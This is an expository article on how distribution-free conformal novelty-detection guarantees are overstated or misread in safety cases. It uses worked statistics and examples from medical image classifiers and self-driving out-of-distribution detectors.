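# Misreadings of distribution-free novelty guarantees in AI safety assurance

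## What a distribution-free novelty guarantee promises

A novelty detector is a program that raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the data its designers had. Banks run such detectors on card payments, and engineers run them on sensor readings from machines that may fail. In AI safety, developers usually use one because a trained model can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data. They put the detector in front of the model and send flagged inputs to a human operator or a simpler fallback. The detector becomes part of the system's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

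A distribution-free novelty guarantee is a theorem that limits how often a detector flags normal inputs, without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. The theorem is correct, but people sometimes cite it for more than its proof supports, for instance as evidence that few dangerous inputs go undetected. The overstatement may be in the original paper, or a reader may add it when citing a careful paper. Critics can make the opposite mistake and deny what the theorem does prove. Telling these cases apart takes a little simple mathematics.

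### From scores to p-values

A detector's raw output is an anomaly score, which statisticians also call a nonconformity score. It is a number that is higher when the input looks less normal. An isolation forest, a popular detector, bases its score on how few random splits of the data separate an input from the rest. Other detectors measure the distance from a boundary around the training data, or use some quantity from inside a neural network. Such scores can rank inputs well, but a score of 7.3 means nothing by itself. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, observe that practitioners often choose the alarm threshold by intuition or from a plot, and then cannot tell how often normal inputs will cross it.

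The remedy is to hold some examples back. The designer builds the score from one batch of data and keeps a second batch, the calibration set, out of the training entirely. The detector scores each of the n calibration examples and stores the results. When a new input arrives, the detector scores it too and computes its conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1)

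The value p is the new score's rank, counted from the top, as a fraction. The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself, so p can never be zero. A small p means hardly any calibration example looked as odd as the new input. The designer picks a level α, say 5%, and the detector raises an alarm whenever p is at most α.

With 99 calibration scores and α = 5%, the detector flags an input when no more than 4 of those scores equal or exceed the input's own. If 4 do, p is 5/100 and the alarm sounds. If 5 do, p is 6/100 and the input passes.

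The size of the calibration set also limits how strict the designer can be. With 99 scores, p cannot fall below 1%. If the designer sets α = 0.5%, the detector never raises an alarm, and the theorem still holds. At α = 5%, the detector needs at least 19 calibration examples to be able to raise an alarm.

### The rank argument

Here, a normal input is one drawn from the distribution that the detector was calibrated on. It may look strange, and it can be dangerous if the calibration data contained dangerous inputs.

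The theorem's only assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new example does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the next, so exchangeability does not require independence. Readings from a machine that slowly wears out are not exchangeable, because their order carries information.

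The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) derives the result from ranks. A version of the argument follows.

The n calibration scores and the new score form a list of n + 1 numbers. Each entry's count is the number of entries in the list that are at least as large as it, including itself. The new input's p-value is its score's count divided by n + 1, so the detector flags the input exactly when that count is at most α(n + 1). Let m be α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number. In the example, m = 5.

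At most m entries in the list can have a count of m or less. All the entries that qualify are at least as large as the smallest of them, so the smallest one's count includes them all, and that count is at most m.

By exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to occupy any place in the ordering, so all n + 1 entries have the same chance of qualifying. On average at most m of them qualify, so each qualifies with probability at most m/(n + 1) ≤ α. A normal input therefore sets off the alarm with probability at most α. In the example, the limit is 5/100, and the probability is exactly 5% when scores cannot tie.

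The step about equal chances requires the designer to fix the scoring function before looking at the calibration examples. A detector trained on those examples would tend to give them low novelty scores, so a fresh normal input would stand out merely because the detector had not trained on it. The guarantee also no longer follows if someone chooses between two finished models by comparing their errors on the calibration set, a case that Angelopoulos and his co-authors set as an exercise. Some off-the-shelf detectors fail the condition by design. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn users of their software against several, including COPOD and ECOD, because these detectors have no fixed scoring function after training.

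### Why the result is worth having

The proof does not depend on what the score measures or how well it measures it, so the score can come from a neural network that nobody understands. The proof also does not use the shape of the data distribution, which must be known to attach an error rate to a conventional threshold such as "three standard deviations above the mean". The proof holds for 99 calibration examples or for 19, whereas many statistical results are only approximate unless the sample is large.

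That combination is rare, and it suits modern machine learning, where the model is usually opaque and the data follow no simple distribution. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) treats the method as a wrapper for any detector trained on clean data. Hennhöfer and his co-authors have implemented it in a Python package called nonconform, which can calibrate a trained detector, even one already in service, on a fresh set of normal examples without retraining. This is a real gain for safety engineers, who get an error rate with a proof and a short list of conditions to check instead of a threshold chosen by eye.

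### False alarms and misses

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it flags a normal input, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. A miss occurs when it fails to flag a novel input, meaning one from any distribution other than that of normal inputs, whether harmless or dangerous. The miss rate is the share of novel inputs it fails to flag, or the share of dangerous ones where those are the concern. One minus the miss rate is the detection rate, which statisticians call power.

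The theorem concerns false alarms. The miss rate depends on the distribution that a given kind of novel input comes from, called the alternative distribution, which does not appear in the proof. It also depends heavily on the quality of the score, which is irrelevant to the proof. Bates and colleagues ran isolation forests on several standard data sets, with a procedure meant to keep false alarms to 20% of all alarms. The detectors found 98% of the outliers in space-shuttle data, about 1% in a data set called Cover and none in one called ALOI. In all three cases, the average share of alarms that were false was below 20%.

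People easily confuse the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal inputs that get flagged, with the share of alarms that are false. If 10,000 inputs arrive and 10 of them are novel, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 500 normal inputs. Even if it also catches all 10 novel ones, about 98% of its alarms are false, and the theorem still holds. An operator who expected 5% of the alarms to be false would soon stop trusting the detector.

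### One calibration set or the average of many

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. But a company usually collects one calibration set, freezes the threshold and runs the detector on everything that follows. Its false-alarm rate then depends on the particular set it drew. Bates and his co-authors imagine a firm in this position, with a single expensive data set, and remark that a guarantee about the average over many such firms may not satisfy any one of them.

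If the scores have a continuous distribution, one firm's long-run false-alarm rate in the example has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds the fifth-largest calibration score, so its false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that score above that point. Each of the 99 calibration scores has such a share, and these shares behave like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate is the fifth-smallest of them, so it follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution.

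For other sizes and levels, the distribution is Beta(m, n + 1 − m), with m as in the proof. Bates and colleagues credit this result to Vovk (2012), *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. The marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out for the closely related problem of prediction sets. The distribution's tail determines how often someone draws an unfavourable calibration set.

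Under Beta(5, 95), about 44% of calibration sets give a false-alarm rate above 5%, between 9% and 10% give a rate above 8%, and roughly one in forty gives a rate above 10%, double the stated figure. Running the detector for longer does not help, because the threshold stays fixed. More calibration data reduces the spread, but slowly. Using 1,599 examples instead of 99 brings the standard deviation down to about half a percentage point. Lower alarm levels need even more data, because the spread relative to α shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(nα). Bates and colleagues note that a detector set to 1% may well run above 1.5% even with 1,600 calibration points.

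The false alarm rate in a short run varies more than the long-run rate does. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the exact distribution of the rate for a batch of any size. In the example, the next 100 normal inputs would produce 5 false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 9 false alarms in the first 100 would be poor evidence of a fault.

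A firm that wants an assurance about its own detector needs a calibration-conditional guarantee, one that holds, with stated confidence, for the calibration set actually in use. This is also called a "training-conditional" guarantee, and *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) calls it "PAC-style", short for "probably approximately correct". To get one, the firm makes the threshold stricter until the Beta distribution gives a small enough probability that the long-run false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen limit. Suppose the firm has 99 calibration scores and wants 90% confidence that this rate is at most 5%. It must then flag an input only when at most 1 calibration score is as large as the input's score, whereas the marginal rule allowed 4. Allowing 2 would give only about 88% confidence. The average false-alarm rate falls to 2%.

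Strengthening the guarantee lowers the detection rate. Bates and colleagues built an even stronger version, which covers every alarm level at once, and compared it with the ordinary p-values on the same data sets and with the same 20% target. The average detection rate fell from 68% to 61% on credit-card fraud and from 42% to 10% on a data set of digits.

The stronger guarantee also requires a stronger assumption about the data. Angelopoulos and his co-authors prove it for independent draws from one distribution, and explain that exchangeability alone is not enough. Both versions average over new inputs, even the one that conditions on the calibration set, so neither is a guarantee about one particular input. A guarantee for each input is generally impossible without further assumptions.

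### The sentence the theorem licenses

With 99 calibration examples and α = 5%, the marginal theorem supports this sentence and nothing stronger:

Suppose the calibration inputs and a new input are exchangeable, and the designer fixed the score without using any of them. Then the detector flags the new input with probability at most 5%. This probability is an average over the draw of both the calibration set and the new input.

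It is an awkward sentence to put in a safety case or an abstract, and people shorten it. Three stronger sentences often take its place:

- "The detector's verdict on this input has at most a 5% chance of being wrong." This claims per-input reliability, a stated error probability for one particular input, where the theorem has an average over a stream of them.
- "The detector misses at most 5% of dangerous inputs." Here the 5% has moved from normal inputs to dangerous ones.
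- "In deployment, the detector will flag at most 5% of normal inputs." The condition about exchangeability has gone, and so has the average over calibration sets.

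## An average error rate read as reliability for one patient

It is a natural mistake to read an average error rate of 5% as the error rate for the case at hand. Medicine offers well-documented examples, because doctors treat one patient at a time and want to know how far to trust an algorithm's answer for that patient. In a 2023 *Nature Medicine* commentary, *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues complained that medical AI tools may be accurate only on average. When a patient asks "Are you sure?", they wrote, such tools cannot consistently give an accurate answer. They proposed conformal prediction as a way to get from population-level uncertainty to "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual".

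The novelty guarantee comes from a family of methods called conformal prediction. In diagnosis, these methods usually produce a prediction set, a shortlist of possible labels, instead of an alarm. The designer takes held-out images with known diagnoses (the calibration set) and scores how badly each true diagnosis fits the model's output, for example as one minus the probability the model gave it. The designer then uses these scores to set a threshold. For a new image, the shortlist contains every label that scores at or below the threshold. Coverage is the share of patients whose shortlist contains the true diagnosis. By the rank argument, coverage is at least the level the designer chose, such as 90%, on average over patients and calibration sets.

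So the remedy is also accurate only on average, because the 90% applies across patients, not to any particular patient's list. The commentary is right that the shortlist depends on the patient, and that a long one is a reason for the doctor to investigate further. But Banerji and colleagues cite Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* among the tools for "personalised measures of uncertainty", although Vovk proves there that an exact guarantee for each individual is impossible without further assumptions.

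The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, used this commentary as her example of the first of four misconceptions she had met in medical papers. Two of the others are that the score itself protects against changes in the data, and that a method can be robust to such changes without extra assumptions. In reply to a reader's comment, Hullman suggested that the first misconception is so common because the method uses information about the patient to build the shortlist, and people mistake that for a guarantee about that patient.

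*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistake to a familiar misreading of 95% confidence intervals, in which people, even researchers, attach the 95% to the one interval in front of them. Other medical papers get it right. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025), a paper on MRI scans, warns clinicians that its guarantees are marginal. *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the earlier commentary, is more cautious than the commentary was and calls the statistical frameworks for personalised assessments "currently incomplete".

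### Ten calibration images

A hospital normally has only one calibration set, so it doesn't get the average over many. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured the effect of this using a public collection of colon tissue images, each showing one of nine tissue types, two of them associated with cancer. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images and divided the rest into two parts. They drew many small calibration sets from one part and used the other to measure the coverage each set produced, with a target of 90%.

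Average coverage was above 90% for calibration sets of 10, 50 and 200 images, as the theorem requires. But 19% of the 10-image sets gave coverage below 85%. Some of the 50-image sets did too, but none of the 200-image sets did.

The 19% is easy to check. With ten calibration scores and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the ten. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten calibration images come from the 85% of images with the lowest scores, which has a probability of 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 19.7%. The calculation doesn't depend on colon tissue or on the classifier, so a similar experiment on skin photographs should give about the same figure. The Beta distribution of realised rates gives about 11% for calibration sets of 50 and 1.5% for sets of 200.

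Kladny and colleagues object to how people cite the theorem. Because the theorem holds for a calibration set of any size, a clinician may conclude that ten images are enough. That would be reasonable if the hospital repeatedly collected new calibration sets, which the researchers consider infeasible.

Kladny and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that guarantees for a single calibration set become useful only when the set is very large. With 200 images, the formula they quote gives more than 98% confidence that coverage is at least 85%. A hospital with only 22 images could be 90% confident that coverage is at least 90% if it used the largest of the 22 scores as its threshold, since 0.9 to the 22nd power is just under 10%. Its shortlists would be longer, with average coverage of about 96%. They do exempt some methods from their criticism, including "PAC confidence sets", which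 rest on this kind of reasoning.

Another option is "full" conformal prediction, which uses the same data for training and calibration instead of setting images aside. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) recommends it as a more stable choice when data are scarce. But Duchi (2025) points out in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* that, without stronger assumptions, full conformal methods cannot guarantee coverage for the particular sample in hand, whereas methods with a separate calibration set can.

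These results also apply directly to novelty alarms. The anomaly score replaces the true label's score, and a normal image that scores above the threshold sets off a false alarm. This corresponds to a shortlist that omits the true label, so coverage becomes one minus the false-alarm rate. With ten calibration images and α = 10%, about one calibration set in five gives a false-alarm rate above 15%. However, a false alarm mostly wastes a pathologist's time, while a shortlist that omits the true diagnosis can hide a cancer.

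### The average over patients

More calibration images would solve the hospital's problem with unlucky calibration sets, but the error rate would still be an average over patients, not the chance of error for any one of them.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for the likely effect of a drug. The ranges are right for 95% of patients overall, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients. A young patient therefore can't assume that their own range has a 95% chance of being right.

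Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to recognise seven skin conditions and calibrated them on 500 images. Overall coverage met its target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma.

The same paper cites published work in which researchers kept only the shortlists with a single label and treated those as the trustworthy answers. The guarantee does not support this. For a test with two possible results, "benign" and "malignant", and a 90% target, a method could list both results for 90% of patients and give a single wrong answer to the other 10%. Coverage would be 90%, but every single-label answer would be wrong. In the skin experiment, single-label answers were more accurate than the target, but that was because the network's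 confidence was informative.

For a novelty alarm the point is even plainer. Once the designer has fixed the score and the threshold, no randomness remains: the detector flags a given image every time or never. The 5% is a share of the stream of normal images, and the stream can be very uneven. Suppose that one normal tissue type makes up 4% of cases and that the detector flags it every time. If the detector flags about 1% of the other normal cases, the overall rate is still 5%:

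0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 1.04% ≈ 5%

Out of 10,000 normal images, the detector flags all 400 of the rare type and about 100 of the remaining 9,600. A pathologist who works mainly with the rare type would find the alarm useless, while one who never sees that type would get fewer false alarms than the stated rate suggests.

This example is plausible because an anomaly score is supposed to be high for unusual inputs, and a rare tissue type is unusual. A detector that flags the top 5% of scores will therefore tend to concentrate its false alarms on rare but normal cases.

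### What a p-value of 2% means

A conformal p-value looks even more like a statement about one input, since the detector computes a new one each time. It estimates how often a normal image would look at least as odd as this one, so a p-value of 2% does not mean that the image has a 2% chance of being normal. That probability also depends on how common novel images are and how often they get such a score.

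Suppose there are 99 calibration images and scores cannot tie. A normal image then has a 1% probability of getting a p-value of exactly 2%. Suppose also that an image from a faulty scanner has a 20% probability of getting this p-value. The probability that an image with a p-value of 2% is normal then depends on the share of a hospital's images that come from the faulty scanner. If one in 1,000 does, the probability is about 98%, because 0.999 × 1% is about fifty times as large as 0.001 × 20%. If half do, it is just under 5%, and if none do, it is 100%.

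Readers can make the same mistake with large p-values. An image with a p-value of 60% does not have a 60% chance of being normal, and a dangerous image can easily have a p-value that high if the score does not distinguish it from normal images.

Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, distinguish a conformal result, which certifies that a procedure meets its error rate, from a probability that someone can update as new evidence comes in. They recommend conformal methods as a final check, with a proper probability model underneath if later decisions depend on the uncertainty. A safety engineer would therefore be wrong to multiply a p-value into a risk calculation as though it were the probability that an input is normal.

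### Why nobody can guarantee the individual case

Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* shows that any method that gives each patient a 90% guarantee, whatever the data distribution, must give useless answers.

If images are so varied that the same one never recurs, then any image has a region of similar images around it so small that the hospital's data will almost certainly contain none of them. A second hospital could be identical to the first, except that every image in this region shows cancer-associated stroma. The two hospitals' data would almost always look the same, so the method would produce the same shortlists in both.

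In the second hospital, the guarantee requires the method to list cancer-associated stroma for images in the region at least 90% of the time. The method cannot distinguish the two hospitals, so it must list stroma that often in the first hospital too. The same argument applies to each of the other eight types. Every type must therefore appear on the shortlist at least 90% of the time, and the average shortlist must contain at least 8.1 of the nine. When the method predicts a number instead of a label, its intervals must have infinite expected length.

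*Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (Vovk, 2024) gives a still simpler illustration. In a long series of examples, each with a different input, the label has always equalled the input. We can reasonably expect the next label to equal its input too, because otherwise the only exception in the series would happen to come last. But if we treat the inputs as fixed and ask only about the new one, its label could be anything without further assumptions, because no earlier example had the same input.

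A version of the argument applies to novelty detectors. Suppose a detector flagged every normal input with probability at most 5%, whatever the normal distribution was, with the probability taken over calibration sets. For any kind of novel image, there could be a hospital where that kind is normal but so rare that it almost never appears in the calibration data. The detector can flag it at most 5% of the time there. A hospital where it never occurs would have practically the same calibration data, so the detector can flag it at most 5% of the time there too, which is no better than flagging 5% of all images at random.

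The proofs still allow guarantees for individual patients in some cases. If an exact input recurs often, a designer can calibrate on its earlier occurrences. Assumptions about the data also help, such as that similar patients have similar outcomes, but the guarantee is then no longer distribution-free.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however anyone defines the group. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall, because a group of that size with an error rate above 5% would by itself push the overall error rate above 0.5%. They proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this approach, which usually makes the prediction intervals very wide.

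A novelty detector can use the same method to limit false alarms on the rare tissue type. With α = 0.2%, no group that makes up at least 4% of normal inputs can have an average false-alarm rate above 5%. But the detector then needs at least 499 calibration examples before it can raise any alarm, and it will miss more novel inputs.

### Calibrating by group

An error guarantee can hold within each group if the designer names the groups in advance. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* motivates this with a method that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. Vovk remarks that both groups could object to calling its error rate 5%. The solution is to compare each new case only with calibration cases from the same group. The rank argument then works within each group, so the error rate is at most 5% for men and at most 5% for women. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the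 same approach for any division of the inputs into bins that the designer fixes beforehand.

A new patient's true class is unknown at diagnosis, so *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a method that tries each label in turn. The method tests "cancer" against a threshold from the cancer cases and "normal" against one from the normal cases. A hospital can then have 95% coverage both among patients who have cancer and among those who do not.

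Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, apply this idea to novelty. Their method flags an input only if it looks unusual for every known class. A normal image of the rare tissue type can be flagged only if it looks unusual for its own type, which happens at most 5% of the time on average, so the detector can no longer flag the whole type. But a novel image goes unflagged if it resembles even one known type.

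Groups often overlap, as age bands and skin colours do. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows how to cover any finite list of overlapping groups with one calibration set. The simpler version of the method may cover a group more often than necessary. With n calibration cases, the excess is at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of the population. For five groups, 2,000 calibration cases and a group that makes up 5% of patients, that is at most 5 percentage points, so a 90% target gives that group between 90% and 95% coverage.

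All these guarantees still average over the patients in a group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that also handles partial membership of groups. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per group, so halving the error takes four times as many examples, and no method can improve on that rate. This makes small groups difficult. A condition that accounts for 2% of cases contributes about ten images to a calibration set of 500. If the hospital calibrates that condition separately, it again has only ten images and a one-in-five chance of coverage below 85%.

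Small groups have a further disadvantage for novelty alarms. If a detector compares images only with others from the same scanner, and a new scanner has no calibration images yet, every image from it gets a p-value of 1 and none is flagged. At α = 5%, the detector cannot flag any image from the new scanner until it has 19 calibration images from it, even though images from an unfamiliar scanner may be what the hospital wanted to catch.

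Some conformal methods give guarantees for classes or groups, which is why Hullman objects to sceptical papers that treat every conformal method as if it were the simplest one, whose guarantee holds only on average over everybody. Mehrtens and colleagues give that impression when they write in their abstract that conformal predictions "are not reliable for subsets of the data". They later acknowledge the methods for classes and groups, but object that these need separate calibration data for every combination of attributes. Gibbs and colleagues partly answer this objection by letting groups share data, but rare conditions still need enough examples of their own.

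Mehrtens and colleagues also ask whether a hospital with that many extra images should use them to train a better classifier instead. Doing so might well shorten the shortlists, but it would not give the hospital a limit on how often they leave out melanoma.

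## A false-alarm limit read as a limit on missed dangers in driving

A false alarm in a self-driving car usually means that the car slows down for nothing or asks a human to take over, while a miss can kill someone. People who assess these cars therefore want a limit on misses. They can mistake a theorem that limits an "error rate" for such a limit, although the theorem covers only normal inputs and so limits only false alarms.

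### A detector for unfamiliar camera images

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built an early detector of this kind and tested it on a simulated emergency braking system. ("Out-of-distribution" is the usual term for novel inputs.) A neural network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a learned controller used the estimate to brake. The network was trained on images with no more than light rain (0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100), and its estimates were off by about half a metre on average. In one run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 metres and the car crashed. The rain affected only the images, not the car's grip on the road.

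The researchers tried two anomaly scores. The first uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and generates new versions of it. The score is the squared difference between the image and a generated version, which tends to be large for images unlike the training data. The second uses a network trained to map normal images close to a central point, and the score is the squared distance between the mapped image and that point. The calibration set contained 2,040 images.

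A single frame's p-value is a poor reason to brake. The simulated camera took 20 frames a second, so with α = 1% a detector that judged each frame separately would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. Cai and Koutsoukos instead combined N p-values into one number:

M = the average, over all ε between 0 and 1, of (ε × p₁^(ε−1)) × … × (ε × p_N^(ε−1))

Small p-values make M large. At ε = 0.5, a p-value of 1% multiplies the product by 5, while a p-value of 100% halves it. Ten p-values of 50% give an M of about 0.2, and ten of 1% give about 180 million. If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, M averages 1, so a huge value is strong evidence that the images have changed.

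With the autoencoder, the N p-values come from N generated versions of the current frame. At each frame, the detector adds the logarithm of M to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, resetting the total to zero if it would go negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With the other score, the p-values come from the last N frames, and the detector raises an alarm whenever the logarithm of M is high enough.

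The paper's "well-calibrated false alarm rate" is the conformal guarantee for individual p-values. It does not carry over to the final alarm, which depends on how the p-values vary together. Consecutive frames look alike, and the paper acknowledges that p-values from a window of frames may not be independent. It treats the autoencoder's p-values as independent, but these all come from the same frame, so an odd but normal frame can make them all small at once. A speed-limit sign did this in one of the paper's normal runs. The alarm thresholds came from a search for settings with an average delay under 25 frames.

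The final alarm's performance therefore has to be measured. In 200 simulated runs, 92 had rain above the training range and 108 did not. At every reported setting, the detector caught all 92 and raised false alarms in at most 2 of the other 108. The average delay was between 12 and 21 frames, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second, during which a car at 90 km/h travels about 15 to 25 metres.

These are good results for rain. If the search for thresholds used different runs, zero misses in 92 runs gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3.2% for simulated rain that builds up in the same way. This result gives no limit for fog, low sun or a fallen tree, and Cai and Koutsoukos did not claim one. They called the false-alarm rate calibrated and reported misses and delays as simulation results. It would be a mistake to combine these claims and conclude that the theorem explains why there were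 no misses.

### Flagging at random

A detector could ignore the camera and use a random number as each frame's anomaly score. The scores are exchangeable, so the theorem applies, and with α = 5% the detector flags at most 5% of normal frames. But it also flags only about 5% of frames that show a child in the road or any other danger, and misses the rest. A detector can do even worse if its designer reverses the score by mistake. It then flags the most ordinary frames and may miss every danger, but the theorem still holds.

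A detector that randomly flags each frame with 5% probability raises at least one alarm in 99.4% of 100-frame runs. If a test counts any alarm during a run as a detection, this detector will appear to catch nearly every dangerous run. It would also raise alarms in nearly every normal run, so the low false-alarm count in the rain experiment is an important part of the evidence.

Cai and Koutsoukos's second experiment used a different simulated driving system and black lines painted on the road to steer the car off course. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 attacked runs, but the paper gives no false-alarm count for normal runs of this system. The detector was probably responding to the lines, since the p-values in the run that the paper plots are almost zero, but the 105 alarms alone don't establish that.

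### A million frames

Suppose a car records a million frames, about 14 hours of driving at 20 frames a second, and 100 of them show some novel danger. If the false-alarm limit α is 1%, a detector operating at that limit produces about 10,000 false alarms. It could flag anywhere from 0 to 100 of the dangerous frames.

| Detector | Dangerous frames flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Dangerous frames among those not flagged |
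|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to this danger | 0 | 0% | 1.01 in 10,000 |
| Random | about 1 | 0.01% | 1.00 in 10,000 |
| Catches half | 50 | 0.5% | 0.51 in 10,000 |
| Perfect | 100 | 1% | 0 |

Without a detector, a frame has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. With a detector whose detection rate is unknown, the chance that an unflagged frame is dangerous could be anywhere from 0 to 1.01 in 10,000. A safety case could truthfully include the claim that more than 99.98% of unflagged frames are safe, but the same is true of all frames in a car with no detector.

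Real detectors vary almost as much as the ones in the table. In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) tested a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. With one common anomaly score set to a 10% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 97% of images from a collection of scenes but only 42% of photographs of house numbers. When they combined nine scores at the same nominal rate, it caught 95% to 98% of each of four novel data sets.

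That is a large improvement, but it was measured on four data sets and is not guaranteed on others. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without prior information about the possible novel inputs, and general theorems make this limit precise.

### A limit on the share of alarms that are false

Some conformal methods instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues used such a limit in their experiments on standard data sets, and *GridAnchor* (2026) applies the same approach to claims made by AI agents that help run electricity grids. Because the share counts as zero when there are no alarms, a detector that never raises one satisfies a limit of 10%. The limit therefore doesn't mean that the detector catches 90% of dangers, though it may sound that way.

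This can happen even with an excellent score. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of a batch of N inputs. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/N, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. If there is no such k, it flags nothing.

Take the million frames as one batch, with a limit of 10% and 2,040 calibration frames. The smallest possible p-value is 1/2,041, so the procedure can flag something only if at least 4,900 frames have p-values that small or nearly so:

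4,900 × 10% / 1,000,000 ≈ 1/2,041

Suppose that all 100 dangerous frames score higher than every calibration frame. On average, about 490 normal frames will too, so about 590 frames share the smallest possible p-value. That is far too few for the procedure to flag any of them, so it almost certainly flags nothing. It then misses all 100 dangerous frames and still satisfies the guarantee. With 100,000 calibration frames, it would typically flag all 100 dangerous frames, along with about 10 normal ones.

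### Two meanings of "false positive"

Benchmarks add to the confusion. Many papers rate detectors by their "FPR at 95% TPR", the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. The meaning of this metric depends on which inputs count as positive.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, count novel inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of the novel test images, then report the false positive rate, which is the share of normal images it also flags. Magesh and colleagues point out that some other papers count normal inputs as positive. The threshold is then set so that the detector accepts 95% of normal images, and the false positive rate is the share of novel images it also accepts. A false positive rate of 30% is therefore a false-alarm rate in the first case and a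 miss rate in the second.

In a conformal paper, a proven limit on the "false positive rate" is a limit on false alarms. A reader used to the convention in which "positive" means a familiar input will take it for a limit on misses, even if the paper defines its terms correctly.

Novello and colleagues want to make benchmark results safe enough to use in certification. A measured false-alarm rate can be too low by luck, so they raise it using Bates and colleagues' correction, which covers all alarm levels at once. They set the confidence at 99% in their main experiment. They apply the correction to the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate and to AUROC, the probability that a random novel image scores higher than a random normal one. The correction usually lowers AUROC by one or two percentage points. That is a small drop for a certifier, but leading methods often differ by less.

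The corrected metrics still take the detection rate directly from the novel test images. If a detector catches 95 out of 100, its true detection rate for images of that kind could well be 92%. An assessor could allow for this with a similar correction, given enough independent examples, but it would not cover other kinds of novelty. The kind of novelty matters more than the correction does. Novello and colleagues' benchmark included a detector that measures distance to the nearest training images. Its AUROC was 93.5% on novel images very different from the normal ones and 81.8% on more similar ones. The correction lowered these figures to 92.3% and 80.3%. A certificate based on the very different images would provide little evidence of how well the detector handles the more similar ones.

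The p-value formula printed in the same paper has its inequality reversed, so the most ordinary images would get the smallest p-values and be the first flagged as novel. This is evidently a misprint, because the paper's other formulas have the right direction. But the false-alarm guarantee printed just below the formula also holds for the misprinted version.

### Later monitors for driving

Later work on driving has looked beyond single images. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, monitor how well a car predicts the movements of other vehicles. Their method is not conformal, but their description of it invites the same misreading. The average detection delay was 8.2 time steps when the designer knew how errors would behave in the novel conditions, and 12.4 when the designer did not. The false-alarm rate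 stayed at about 3.5%, and from this they concluded that the system "maintains reliable safety bounds". But the delay, which grew by about half, matters more for a car approaching a hazard.

Their next paper, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), does prove a limit on delay. Its monitor compares blocks of recent prediction errors with errors from normal driving. The limit holds only if the new errors differ from the normal ones by more than a set amount, and the proof assumes that errors follow a certain kind of random process. The permitted delay grows as the change approaches the smallest one the method can handle. This is a guarantee about detection, but it depends on an assumption about how the new errors are distributed.

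Guo and Su tested the monitor on recorded traffic in which they had shifted vehicles' paths by about half a metre on average, enough to more than double the prediction error. At a threshold that caught 95% of the altered cases, the false-alarm rate was 24% on highways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense city traffic.

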